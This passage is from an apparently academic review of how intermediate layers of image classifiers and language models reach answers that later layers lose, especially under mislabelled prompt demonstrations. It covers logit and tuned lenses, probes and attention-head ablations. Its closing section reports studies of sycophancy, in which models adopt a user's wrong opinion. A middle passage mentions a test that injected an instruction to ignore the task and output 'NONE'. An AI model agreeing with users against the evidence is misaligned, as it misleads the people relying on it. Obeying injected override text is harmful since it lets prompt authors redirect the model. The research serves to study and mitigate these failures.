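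A plot of accuracy against reasoning length can show a drop even when no answers have gotten worse. Suppose four chains are still running at 2,000 tokens and three currently have the correct answer. If two of the correct ones then finish, accuracy among the remaining chains falls from 75% to 50% although no answer has changed. For the 1.5-billion-weight model, accuracy among the unfinished chains fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Chains that kept running improved by 8.5 points over that range, but the chains that finished were mostly correct, and their removal lowered the figure by 16.8 points. In all six models tested, chains that kept running improved on average.

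This effect may also contribute to the curve reported by Caldarella and colleagues, in which the probability of staying correct drops to about 0.2 roughly 100 lines after the first correct answer. Chains that stop soon after that answer may not count towards the later part of the curve. Easy images leave image networks at early exits, and Kaya and colleagues avoided a similar problem there by running every image through all seven classifiers.

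## Overthinking in language models shown false examples

A language model that learns a task from its prompt can also learn the prompt's mistakes. Halawi and colleagues gave models prompts full of wrongly labelled examples and measured accuracy at every layer. In some models a middle layer was clearly more accurate than the last one, but in others the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

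### The prompts and the scoring

The experiment used 14 text-classification datasets, covering sentiment, hate speech, topics, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Six have two labels, five have three, and the others have four, six and fourteen. The experiment also used two toy tasks. One was to sort objects into sports, animals and plants, and the other was to label film reviews "A" or "B" instead of "Positive" or "Negative".

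The 11 models had between 410 million and 20 billion weights. Eight were ordinary pretrained models (GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Llama-2-7B and four sizes of Pythia). The other three were versions of GPT2-XL, GPT-J and GPT-NeoX further trained to follow instructions.

The main test used permuted labels. In a news task with the labels World, Sports, Business and Science, every sports story in the prompt might be labeled Business and every business story Science. If a task has only two labels, they swap. For each model and dataset, Halawi and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts, each with its own examples and permutation. They varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 40, or from 0 to 20 for GPT2-XL, which accepts only shorter prompts. Two milder tests used other labels: one made every label random, and the other kept half the labels correct and permuted the rest.

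They scored answers by calibrated accuracy, because a language model often favours one label whatever the input. Suppose a model gives "True" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for four sentence pairs, and only the first two are paraphrases. Choosing the more probable label gives "True" every time, for an accuracy of 50%. Calibrated accuracy compares each probability with the dataset's median, here 0.75, so it correctly labels the first two pairs "True" and the last two "False".

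Calibrated accuracy measures how well a layer ranks the inputs, so a layer can score well and still give wrong answers. Without calibration, GPT-J's early layers did no better than guessing on some datasets, although a middle layer still beat the last one on most of them.

### The effect on the final answer

With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's final accuracy averaged 65.5% when the labels were true and 37.4% when they were permuted, a gap of 28 percentage points. The gap was 15 points with random labels and 12 with half-correct ones. The gap tended to widen as the prompt got longer, and accuracy fell smoothly as the share of permuted labels rose from 20% to 80%.

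Picking labels at random would score 36.8% on average over the 14 datasets, so GPT-J with permuted labels does barely better than guessing. But its errors are not random. On tasks with more than two labels, where a wrong answer need not follow the false pattern, GPT-J gave the answer that the pattern called for about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as it did with none.

### The critical layer

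Halawi and colleagues applied each model's output layer to the hidden state after every layer to find where true and false demonstrations begin to have different effects. Accuracy was similar for both kinds of prompt in the early layers, but in later layers it kept improving with true demonstrations and declined with false ones.

They call the point of separation the critical layer and define it as the layer where the accuracy gap first reaches half its final size. In GPT-J, the critical layer was between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. It was layer 9 in Pythia-6.9B, between layers 13 and 17 in Llama-2-7B, and between layers 10 and 13 in the instruction-trained GPT-NeoX.

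The halfway rule would give a critical layer even if the curves drifted apart gradually. GPT-J has 28 layers, so if the gap grew by one point per layer, it would end at 28 points and the rule would select layer 14, where the gap is half that. The evidence for an abrupt split is the shape of the curves, which stay close together and then diverge.

False demonstrations also lower accuracy considerably at the layers that give the best answers. At layer 16, GPT-J scored 64.0% with true demonstrations and 47.7% with ones whose labels were permuted, a gap of 16 points. The gap at the last layer was 28 points, so stopping at layer 16 removes only 12 of them.

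### How much better a middle layer does

For each model, Halawi and colleagues chose one intermediate layer and counted the tasks, including the two toy tasks, on which that layer beat the full model under false demonstrations.

| Model | Layer | Tasks on which it beat the full model (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 19 | 16 |
| GPT-J | 16 | 15 |
| GPT-NeoX | 27 | 14 |
| GPT2-XL | 36 | 13 |
| GPT-J, instruction-trained | 17 | 13 |
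| Pythia-2.8B | 13 | 12 |
| GPT2-XL, instruction-trained | 7 | 12 |
| Pythia-410M | 14 | 11 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 5 | 11 |
| Pythia-12B | 16 | 11 |
| GPT-NeoX, instruction-trained | 32 | 11 |

If the middle layer and the full model were equally good and each task were a coin flip, the middle layer would win on at least 13 of 16 tasks about 1% of the time and on at least 11 about 10% of the time. The results for the four models at the bottom of the table are therefore weak evidence by themselves, though the results for all the models point in the same direction. Llama-2-7B matters most because its developers, unlike those of the other models, followed a 2022 rule for matching the amount of training text to a model's size. Its result suggests overthinking is not caused by too little training.

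The averages show larger differences between models. The next table gives calibrated accuracy in per cent for the three models the study examined most closely. The differences were calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Model and layer | False labels: that layer | False labels: last layer | Difference | True labels: that layer | True labels: last layer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
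| GPT-J, 16 | 47.7 | 37.4 | +10.3 | 64.0 | 65.5 | −1.5 |
| GPT2-XL, 30 | 44.6 | 42.0 | +2.7 | 53.7 | 54.2 | −0.5 |
| GPT-NeoX, 32 | 46.1 | 45.2 | +0.9 | 62.2 | 61.7 | +0.5 |

Each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. GPT-J's gain under false labels is far larger than that, while GPT-NeoX's gain of 0.9 points is within the error and so is not evidence of a real improvement. GPT2-XL's gain of 2.7 points is hard to judge, because the standard error of the difference between two accuracies is about 2.1 points if they are independent.

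However, the reported errors may be too large. The 1,000 prompts of a single dataset would give an error of 1.5 points, but the averages cover 14 datasets. If the true error is closer to 0.4 points, GPT2-XL's gain is real but GPT-NeoX's is still doubtful.

The choice of layer adds some uncertainty in the other direction. For GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the averages use layers 30 and 32, but the counts use layers 36 and 27. Halawi and colleagues may have picked these layers after seeing the curves, and the best of more than 40 layers will usually look a little better on the prompts used to pick it than on new ones.

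### When beating the last layer means little

A layer can be more accurate than the full model under false demonstrations without having found the right answer. On a task with two labels, a model that always copied the swapped labels would score 0%, while random guessing would score 50%. On the film reviews labelled "A" and "B", an earlier layer was again more accurate than the final layer under false demonstrations, but it did no better than guessing.

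This is why the comparison with guessing matters as much as the comparison with the last layer. On average, GPT-J at layer 16 beats both, scoring 47.7% against 36.8% for guessing. GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX also beat guessing at their middle layers, but they beat it at the last layer too.

The choice of label words affects the result even with the same reviews. Halawi and colleagues tried 15 ways of writing the prompt for SST-2, the standard set of film reviews. With ten of them, accuracy under false demonstrations rose and then fell across the layers. Four did not show this pattern, and one gave poor accuracy even with true labels.

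The ten formats that showed the effect all used "positive" and "negative" or "good" and "bad" as labels. The four that did not used "Yes" and "No", "True" and "False", or star ratings of 0 and 5. Middle layers seem to classify the review correctly mainly when the label itself names the sentiment, so the model can match the two without inferring the label's meaning from the demonstrations. Fifteen formats on one dataset are not many, but the split is clean and agrees with the result for "A" and "B".

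Overthinking may also occur without false labels. In a preliminary test on eight tasks, Halawi and colleagues inserted an instruction to ignore the task and output "NONE". GPT-NeoX was then more accurate at layer 20 than at its last layer.

### True demonstrations

Overthinking is much milder when the demonstrations are correct. Halawi and colleagues report that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy on most datasets in every model. They suggest that pretraining, which teaches models to predict ordinary text, does not quite match the classification task.

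The averages do not show a benefit. With true labels, stopping early lowered the average by 1.5 points for GPT-J and 0.5 for GPT2-XL, and raised it by 0.5 for GPT-NeoX, all within about one standard error. Small improvements in most cases can still leave the average flat or lower if the few losses are larger. The study also reports a net benefit from removing GPT2-XL's late layers with true labels, but its figures show a drop from 54.2% to 53.7%.

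True demonstrations are the closest match to the ordinary test images used in 2019, because nobody has tampered with either. With true demonstrations, the intermediate layers chosen for the three language models are about as accurate as the last layer.

### Two ways of measuring overthinking

The 2019 and 2023 papers use "overthinking" for two different quantities. Kaya and colleagues count an image as correct if any exit labels it correctly, while Halawi and colleagues read every input at the same layer and compare average accuracies. By the 2023 measure, VGG-16 is the only one of the four frozen image networks that overthinks on Tiny ImageNet, and it loses 0.7 points instead of 16.

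The two measures are related, because the drop in accuracy from one layer to a later one equals the share of answers that become wrong minus the share that become correct. GPT-J's accuracy dropped 10.3 points under false labels, so at least 10.3% of the prompts had a correct answer at layer 16 and a wrong one at the end. The share is higher if the later layers also corrected some answers. GPT-J would therefore overthink by either measure.

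Researchers could not simply apply the 2019 measure to these language tasks. Suppose one layer labels every film review positive and another labels every review negative. Each ignores the review and has an accuracy of 50%, but their cumulative accuracy is 100% because one of them is always right. More labels don't solve the problem, because a language model produces an answer at every layer. If GPT-J's 28 layers each picked a label independently at random on DBpedia, which has fourteen labels, at least one would be right 87% of the time. Real layers tend to repeat each other's answers, which would lower this figure by an unknown amount.

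A fairer per-input count would use one intermediate layer, chosen in advance, and report both how many prompts' answers go from right to wrong after it and how many go from wrong to right. The 2023 study gives only averages, so the number of prompts that changed in each direction is unknown.

Among the image results, the overthinking effect closest in size to GPT-J's is in a backdoored VGG-16, a network given misleading inputs. On images with the white square, exit 4 was 75 percentage points more accurate than the final classifier. Both measures detect overthinking there, as they do in GPT-J with false labels.

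### Evidence from newer models

The 2023 study used models that are now old, and the layer-by-layer tests on newer ones cover only small models of up to 9 billion weights. The most direct replication is *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026), which found the same pattern on eight tasks while testing a stopping rule. Its plots for all eight tasks come from a version of Llama-3-8B given extra training to improve its intermediate answers, so they are weaker evidence about ordinary models.

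*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested a more extreme prompt, in which all eight demonstrations had the same label. The task was to decide whether a description such as "barks, fetches sticks" fits a dog or a cat. When every demonstration had the label "cat", six models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights classified at most 12% of the dog descriptions correctly, compared with 51% to 86% when the labels were balanced. Qwen3-8B got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. This drop is much sharper than the smooth decline in GPT-J.

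In Llama-3.2-1B, accuracy on dog descriptions was about 100% at layers 9 to 11 and fell to 0% by layer 14. Liu reports a more gradual version of the same pattern in Pythia-1B and concludes that the models compute the correct answer and then override it.

However, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy also fell from about 100% to 49% when the labels were balanced. Accuracy was measured only on dog descriptions, so a middle layer that answered "dog" to everything would also score 100%, and the later fall to 49% would mean only that this bias had disappeared. Liu argues that any bias cancels out because both conditions use the same readout. The shared readout keeps bias from distorting the comparison between the two conditions, but it does not show that the middle layers could tell dogs from cats. Testing the same layers on cat descriptions, or calibrating as Halawi and colleagues did, would show whether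 they could.

Small models do not always follow false labels. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) swapped the labels in two sets of film reviews, and 51.6% of answers matched the false label on one set and 52.6% on the other. If the models used only the two labels, they were right a little less than half the time, which is about chance. The paper presents it as a finding that no answer matched both the true and the swapped label, but no answer could, because with two labels the swapped one is always wrong. The study measured only final answers, so it can't show whether a middle layer would have done better.

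Later layers can also make predictions slightly worse when the prompt contains no false examples. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gave six models from the Qwen 3.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 4 families sequences produced by a hidden Markov model, a random process with known rules, so the correct probability of each next symbol was known. The paper read predictions from the models' layers using a readout trained only to reproduce each model's own final output. These predictions were closest to the correct probabilities in the early to middle layers, and later layers moved them slightly away.

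The suggested explanation is that late layers draw on expectations from ordinary text, which do not fit an artificial sequence. This resembles the mismatch that Halawi and colleagues proposed for true demonstrations. However, the result concerns small shifts in probability, which can move a prediction away from the correct probabilities without changing its most likely symbol.

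## What an intermediate answer shows the network knows

Halawi and colleagues conjecture that a model given false examples "knows the right answer, but imitates and says the wrong answer". Kaya and colleagues likewise treat a correct internal answer as one the network itself has reached. Both papers assume that a readout at a middle layer adds nothing of its own, so when the readout gives the right answer, the network had that answer at that layer. The layer accuracies show that the readout gives the right answer, but whether a readout adds anything depends on which readout is used.

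Saying that a middle layer "had the answer" means that some reader, such as a linear probe, can easily extract it, so the result depends partly on the reader. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, point out that a layer cannot add information about the label, because it computes its output only from the previous layer's. In that sense the pixels already contain every answer the network could give, and depth changes only the form of the information. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with a page of code for the same picture. The code contains more information, but a person could recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

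### Classifiers trained on the labels

An internal classifier learns from labelled images, so it can learn to recognise things that the network cannot. Alain and Bengio show this with a small convolutional network for the MNIST digits. Before training the network, they trained linear classifiers on its layers. The classifiers' test error fell from 8% to 2% as the digits passed through layers whose weights were still random.

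Those layers supplied thousands of arbitrary combinations of pixels, and the classifiers used the ones that happened to separate the digits. The biggest improvement came after the first ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so produces combinations that no weighted sum of pixels could.

By the 2019 definition, this untrained network overthinks on about 98% of the digits. Its final layer would be right about 10% of the time, so the destructive effect would be about 88 percentage points. But the network never recognised the digits, so there was no recognition for the later layers to destroy.

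Kaya and colleagues used a single linear layer in each internal classifier partly to observe overthinking "without any interference" from the classifiers. A linear layer limits the interference but doesn't rule it out, since the classifiers on the untrained MNIST network were linear too. The classifiers can also be larger than the network itself. On Tiny ImageNet, they add 7.8 million weights to MobileNet's 3.4 million.

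The network's training matters much more on harder images. When Alain and Bengio trained linear classifiers on a ResNet-50 for ImageNet, the error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block. A linear classifier cannot do this task without the network. The first exit of VGG-16 classified 24% of the Tiny ImageNet images correctly, but it is less certain how much of that depends on what the network had learned. Attaching the same exits to a VGG-16 with random weights would show this.

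Freezing the network ensures that any useful features come from ordinary training. It doesn't show that the network had combined those features into an answer, because the newly trained classifier may have done that. It also doesn't show that later layers use the features in the same way. In a frozen VGG-16, a "lost" answer means that a newly trained classifier could predict the correct label from an intermediate layer, but the network's own classifier could not do so from the last one.

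### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states, can learn by itself. The real task was to name each word's part of speech. The control task gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag out of 45, so "run" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

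On the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. The gap between the two scores, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe did just as well on the real task, but it could have learned almost any labelling of the words.

The next table compares linear probes on ELMo's two layers and on an untrained network that received the same word vectors. The control accuracies can be calculated from the other two columns.

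| States | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on layer 1 are more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely beat probes on an untrained network, but layer 2 has the highest selectivity of the three. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which lets the probe rely on memorised words. This affects any comparison between layers that uses trained classifiers, including the comparison of VGG-16's exits, because one layer can score higher than another by suiting the classifier better.

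Researchers disagree about how much selectivity shows. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, takes high selectivity as a sign that the states encode the property. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, since "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on the control task must come from the probe alone. Its probe scored 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the paper suggested that the probe learns little by itself.

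Control tasks of this kind don't transfer directly to images. A probe can memorise a word's tag because the same words recur in the training and test text, but each test image is new. The untrained network is a more natural control for internal classifiers on images.

Newer work on language models adapts the idea to other shortcuts that probes can exploit. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers patch it into the model. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore compares each probe with a control trained on success labels shuffled among the states at each position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama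 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

### The logit lens

Halawi and colleagues avoided training a reader by using the logit lens, which the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced in a 2020 blog post, *interpreting GPT*. The full model computes its probabilities from the state after the last layer L, and the logit lens puts the state after layer k in its place:

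full model: p = softmax(W × LayerNorm(h(L)))

logit lens: p(k) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(h(k)))

W is the model's output matrix, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers in a state to a standard average and spread. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running sum, so h(L) equals h(k) plus what the later layers add. The logit lens sets that later contribution to zero.

Halawi and colleagues trust the logit lens more than a trained probe. They argue that a probe can easily reach high accuracy when the task is easy and the states have many dimensions. High accuracy with the logit lens means that the state already points towards the right answer along a direction that the model's own output layer uses. A trained linear probe could then find the answer too, but the logit lens can fail where a probe succeeds.

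The running sum is a further reason to trust an intermediate answer. Suppose a prompt mislabels sports stories as Business, and the state at layer 16 gives a new sports story a score of 3 for Sports and 2 for Business. If the later layers add 0.5 to Sports and 2.5 to Business, the final scores are 3.5 and 4.5, and the model answers Business. Ignoring the rescaling, the earlier preference for Sports is still part of the total, but the later layers have outweighed it. In a convolutional network without such a sum, an earlier preference isn't guaranteed to remain part of the final scores.

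*PatchLens* (2026) cautions that the logit lens shows what information is present at a layer, and that information the model relies on later may not rank high among the tokens. Finding an intermediate answer with the logit lens therefore does not show that the later layers use it.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the logit lens works poorly on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and the small OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read, not a plausible next token.

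Even where the logit lens gives sensible words, it favours some tokens regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample and compared the averages at each layer with those of the final output. The difference was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, on a measure that is zero when the averages match. The final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differed by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure, although the models are very different in size.

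One reason an intermediate answer can differ from the final one is that the later layers may add roughly the same thing to every input. Suppose the logit lens scores "True" at 4 and "False" at 2 in a middle layer, but the remaining layers always lower "True" by 3. The model would then favor "False", 2 to 1, even if those layers did nothing specific to this input.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected this by training a translator for each layer, consisting of a matrix A(k) and a constant vector b(k):

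tuned lens: p(k) = softmax(W × LayerNorm(A(k) × h(k) + b(k)))

Each translator's vector approximates what the later layers add on average, and its matrix allows for layers that represent the same feature in different directions. The translators were trained on ordinary text to match the model's own final probabilities. For the largest GPT-2, whose states have 1,600 numbers, a translator has about 2.6 million weights, but its training uses no task labels and so doesn't reward it for learning answers that the model doesn't give.

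Training rewards the tuned lens's translator for doing some of the later layers' work. If an early state contains features that the later layers normally turn into a particular word, the translator can learn to predict that word directly from those features. A tuned-lens reading is best understood as the output that the model would usually produce from such a state. When the prompt contains false demonstrations, the later layers depart from their usual behaviour, so the reading can differ from the final answer even if the model had not settled on an answer at that point.

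Belrose and colleagues also tested whether the lens and the model rely on the same features. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions in the hidden state that most affected the lens, erased each one by setting it to its average value, and let the model finish its computation. The directions with the largest effect on the lens generally had the largest effect on the model too, with a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little on the model. The same test would work for an internal classifier. If erasing the direction that an exit relies on left VGG-16's final answers unchanged, the exit would be using a feature that those answers don't depend on.

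"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" repeats the false-demonstration experiment on three models on which the logit lens works poorly, BLOOM 560M and two sizes of GPT-Neo (1.3B and 2.7B). The task was SICK, which asks whether one sentence follows from another and has three labels. Calibrated accuracy under false demonstrations peaked at 40% to 45% in an early layer of each model and fell to chance by the last layer. The peaks are only about 7 to 12 points above chance, and Halawi and Steinhardt co-wrote the paper, so this is not an independent replication. It does show that the pattern can appear with a different lens.

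### What the median adds

The false-demonstration results also depend on a calibration step after the readout. Calibrated accuracy requires each label's median probability over the whole dataset, which cannot be computed from one forward pass. The same probability can therefore count as "True" or "False" depending on the other inputs in the dataset.

Using the median as the threshold also assumes that the labels are balanced, which Halawi and colleagues arranged in their sampling. If 90 of 100 sentence pairs were paraphrases, this threshold would still label only 50 pairs "True", and 40 answers would be wrong even if the model ranked every pair perfectly.

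For a task with k labels, each label's threshold is set so that a share (k − 1)/k of the inputs fall below it. With four news topics, an input counts as correct if the probability of its true label is in the top quarter of all inputs' probabilities for that label. The model doesn't have to pick a single label, so a story can be in the top quarter for both Sports and Business, and it then counts as correct whichever of the two is true.

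The thresholds correct part of the error in the logit lens. If the later layers always lower "True" by the same amount, the logit lens at a middle layer overstates "True" by that amount for every input, and a median threshold removes the bias. Measuring calibrated accuracy with the logit lens is therefore similar to using a linear probe that takes its weights from the model and one constant per label from the test inputs. Such a probe can learn far less than an internal classifier can.

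With false demonstrations, GPT-J's layer 16 separates the inputs better than its last layer does. That is weaker than having the right answer to each question, which the 2019 definition requires of a classifier given a single image. The gap is narrower than it looks, though, because GPT-J's middle layers still beat the last layer in most of the same cases without calibration.

### Wrong readings at early layers

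A wrong reading is harder to interpret than a right one. The post that introduced the logit lens describes an imaginary model that performs the same computation as GPT-2 but rotates its hidden state at every layer. The rotation would preserve all the information, but the logit lens would produce nonsense. The post suggests that real transformers avoid this because each layer only adds to the state, and because training favours many small changes over a few large ones.

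Information can also be present at another position in the text. In the post's example, the prompt to GPT-2 contains "when people say plasma" in one sentence and stops after "when people say" in a second. The model correctly predicts "plasma", but the logit lens ranks the word low until the very last layers. The early layers kept a trace of the word at its first position, so its low rank at the final position did not mean that the model had lost it.

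The critical layer is where accuracy under true demonstrations separates from accuracy under false ones. If the lens decodes the early layers poorly, both accuracies will stay near chance there, whatever the hidden states contain. False labels could therefore begin to influence the model well before the critical layer.

*A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) applied the logit lens to models that detect fake news and found that the top token in the middle layers is often an ordinary word, not one of the two answer letters. Scoring only the letters hides this, because one letter still scores higher than the other although the model may not yet be choosing between them.

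In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) examined when that choice begins. Using the tuned lens, they found that more than 75% of Pythia-6.9B's top predictions at the first layer were among the ten most common tokens, compared with 33% of its final predictions. On tasks with fixed options, the valid options rose to the top ranks within about the first half of the layers, and their order changed later. On film reviews, the average reading favoured "positive" until the last layer, a constant preference of the kind that a median removes.

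They then tested this without the lens. They copied Pythia's hidden state from a film-review prompt, at the last position before the answer, into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice question. When they did this in an early layer, the model still answered with A, B, C or D. After a certain depth, it answered "positive" or "negative" instead. This depth closely matched the one indicated by the tuned lens.

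In this case the early readings correctly showed no choice between the options, because the state at that position did not yet determine which options the model would use. However, the test covers only the set of options, not the layer at which the model selects the correct one, and the prompts contained no false labels.

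## How the causes differ between classifiers and language models

When the prompt contains false demonstrations, most of the harm that GPT-J's later layers do comes from attention heads that copy labels from the prompt. An image classifier receives a picture without demonstrations, so it has no labels to copy. Later layers can therefore do harm for different reasons in the two kinds of network.

### Late attention heads

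Halawi and colleagues suspected that late attention heads cause overthinking, because attention heads can read earlier positions in the prompt and feed-forward blocks cannot. Heads in late layers read the late hidden states of earlier demonstrations. If those states do not reflect whether a demonstration's label is correct until after the critical layer, only late heads could use that information.

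To test this, they zeroed the output of either the heads or the feed-forward blocks in all late layers and left the other running. The late layers are those after layer 16 in GPT-J, 30 in GPT2-XL and 32 in GPT-NeoX. The table gives calibrated accuracy in per cent, averaged over the 14 datasets.

| Model | Labels | Full model | Without late heads | Without late feed-forward blocks | Without late layers |
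|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | permuted | 37.4 | 47.6 | 38.0 | 47.7 |
| GPT-J | true | 65.5 | 64.5 | 65.8 | 64.0 |
| GPT2-XL | permuted | 42.0 | 46.1 | 42.9 | 44.6 |
| GPT2-XL | true | 54.2 | 54.1 | 52.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-NeoX | permuted | 45.2 | 44.4 | 44.8 | 46.1 |
| GPT-NeoX | true | 61.7 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 62.2 |

With permuted labels, removing GPT-J's late heads raises accuracy by 10.2 points, nearly as much as the 10.3 points gained by removing its late layers entirely. Removing the feed-forward blocks raises it by only about half a point. GPT2-XL shows a similar pattern, though its gain of 4.1 points is only about twice the standard error of such a difference. Removing GPT-NeoX's late heads lowers accuracy slightly, but its late layers reduced accuracy by less than a point to begin with, so there was little to recover. The evidence that attention heads cause overthinking therefore comes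 mostly from GPT-J, the model that overthinks most.

Setting a component to zero is also a crude test. With true labels, GPT-NeoX loses 4.9 points of accuracy when its late feed-forward blocks are set to zero, but none when its late heads are set to zero as well. The late heads probably work badly without the feed-forward blocks they trained alongside, so part of any change in accuracy comes from disrupting the components that remain.

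### False induction heads

Interpretability researchers already knew of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. If "Captain Ahab" appears earlier in a story and the text now reads "Captain", an induction head raises the probability of "Ahab". Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do something similar with classes. When the new input is a vegetable, such a head attends to the labels of earlier vegetables and makes those labels more likely. They call the head a false induction head if those labels are wrong.

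They found candidates with a prefix-matching score:

score = attention to labels of same-class examples − (attention to labels of other examples) / (number of labels − 1)

Suppose the toy prompt has two vegetables, two sports and two animals, and the new input is "beet". A head that puts 30% of its attention on each vegetable's label and 5% on each of the other four labels scores 0.60 − 0.20/2 = 0.50. A head that puts 10% on every label scores 0.20 − 0.40/2 = 0.

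This formula does not depend on the labels being false. In a correctly labelled prompt, the same head would presumably attend to the same places and support the right answer. Ordinary *induction heads* are useful in this way. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) found that removing them lowers few-shot performance far more than removing the same share of random heads.

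In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the scores are low in the early layers and rise around the critical layer. To test causation, Halawi and colleagues removed the five highest-scoring heads from GPT-J, about 1% of its heads. They chose these heads using only the toy task, then tested the model on the 14 real datasets. The gap between true and permuted labels shrank by 38.9% on average, and accuracy with true labels fell by only 1.3 points. The gap shrank by 31% when the labels were random and by 15% when half were correct. Removing five random heads instead widened the gap in those two settings by 19% and 17%, respectively.

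Some of the figures behind these averages are unstable, because when the gap is small, a slight change in accuracy is a large percentage of it. On MRPC, the paraphrase task, removing five random heads closed 23% of the gap for permuted labels and 47% of the gap for random ones. On Ethos, a hate-speech dataset, removing the selected heads closed 29% of the gap, but partly by lowering accuracy with true labels by 6 points.

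Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens to the output of each head on the toy task. On average, the five heads raised the false label's score by 6.5 more than the true label's. For 100 random sets of five heads, the average was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. The lens rescales each head's output to a standard size, so the 6.5 is better evidence of which label the heads promote than of how much they change the final answer.

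Removing the five heads leaves about 61% of the gap. Halawi and colleagues suggest that they missed some of the components responsible, or that setting heads to zero itself harms the model. In the table, removing every late head leaves 16.9 points of the 28.1-point gap, a reduction of 40%, so the five heads seem to account for nearly all of the late heads' effect on the gap. Removing the late layers entirely still leaves 16.3 points, so most of the remaining gap must arise by layer 16.

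### Wrong opinions and other misleading context

Later studies of misleading prompts suggest that false information can enter well before its effect becomes visible. Many of them study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a wrong opinion ("I believe the right answer is B") before multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge. Seven models agreed with the wrong opinion 63.7% of the time on average. In Llama-3.1-8B, the logit lens showed no clear preference in the first ten layers. Between layers 16 and 19, its preference moved towards the correct option if the prompt contained no opinion, and towards the user's option if it did.

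Wang and colleagues describe this as opinion overriding learned knowledge. Their curves fit a different description better. With the opinion present, the correct option never gained a clear lead, so by the 2019 definition the model had no correct internal answer to lose. They also swapped hidden states between the two kinds of prompt, which changed the answers in both directions. However, they did this at layer 32, the model's last, where replacing the state is close to replacing the output, so the swap can't show where the shift begins.

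Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, looked for where the agreement starts in the same model. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly without the opinion and incorrectly with it. They copied the last token's hidden state from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, and measured how far the answer moved back toward the correct one.

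Suppose the correct option's score minus the user's option's score is 4 in the plain run and −2 in the run with the opinion. If copying one layer's state raises the −2 to 1, that layer recovers (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 50% of the difference. The control used prompts without an opinion in which two options had swapped letters, so the correct letter changed for a reason unrelated to a user's opinion.

In the control, copying the state had almost no effect until layer 17, where the logit lens also first showed an answer. With the opinion, the effect began around layer 12, so the opinion had reached the last token about five layers before the lens could detect its consequences.

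A small set of early attention heads caused most of the model's agreement with opinions in the prompt. These heads mattered when the prompt contained an opinion and much less in the control. Removing a few of them eliminated most of the agreement and barely changed accuracy on plain questions. The heads after layer 16 mattered in both cases, and probes showed that they encoded whichever answer the model was about to give. In the Mistral and Gemma models that Chen and colleagues tested, information about the opinion was spread over more heads.

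*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account of persuasive text. Attention heads in the early layers pick up persuasive keywords and redirect a few heads in the middle layers, which copy whichever option they attend to.

These results weaken the inference that a late critical layer implies a late cause. Halawi and colleagues report that the gap between true and false demonstrations emerges as the model starts to give the label words any probability. The critical layer may therefore be where an answer becomes readable, after the false labels have already begun to affect the model. GPT-J's 16-point gap by layer 16 fits this view. Still, the late heads in GPT-J don't look like the general answer-fetching heads in Llama. Removing five of them hardly affected accuracy with true labels, whereas removing heads that fetch every answer should have reduced it more.

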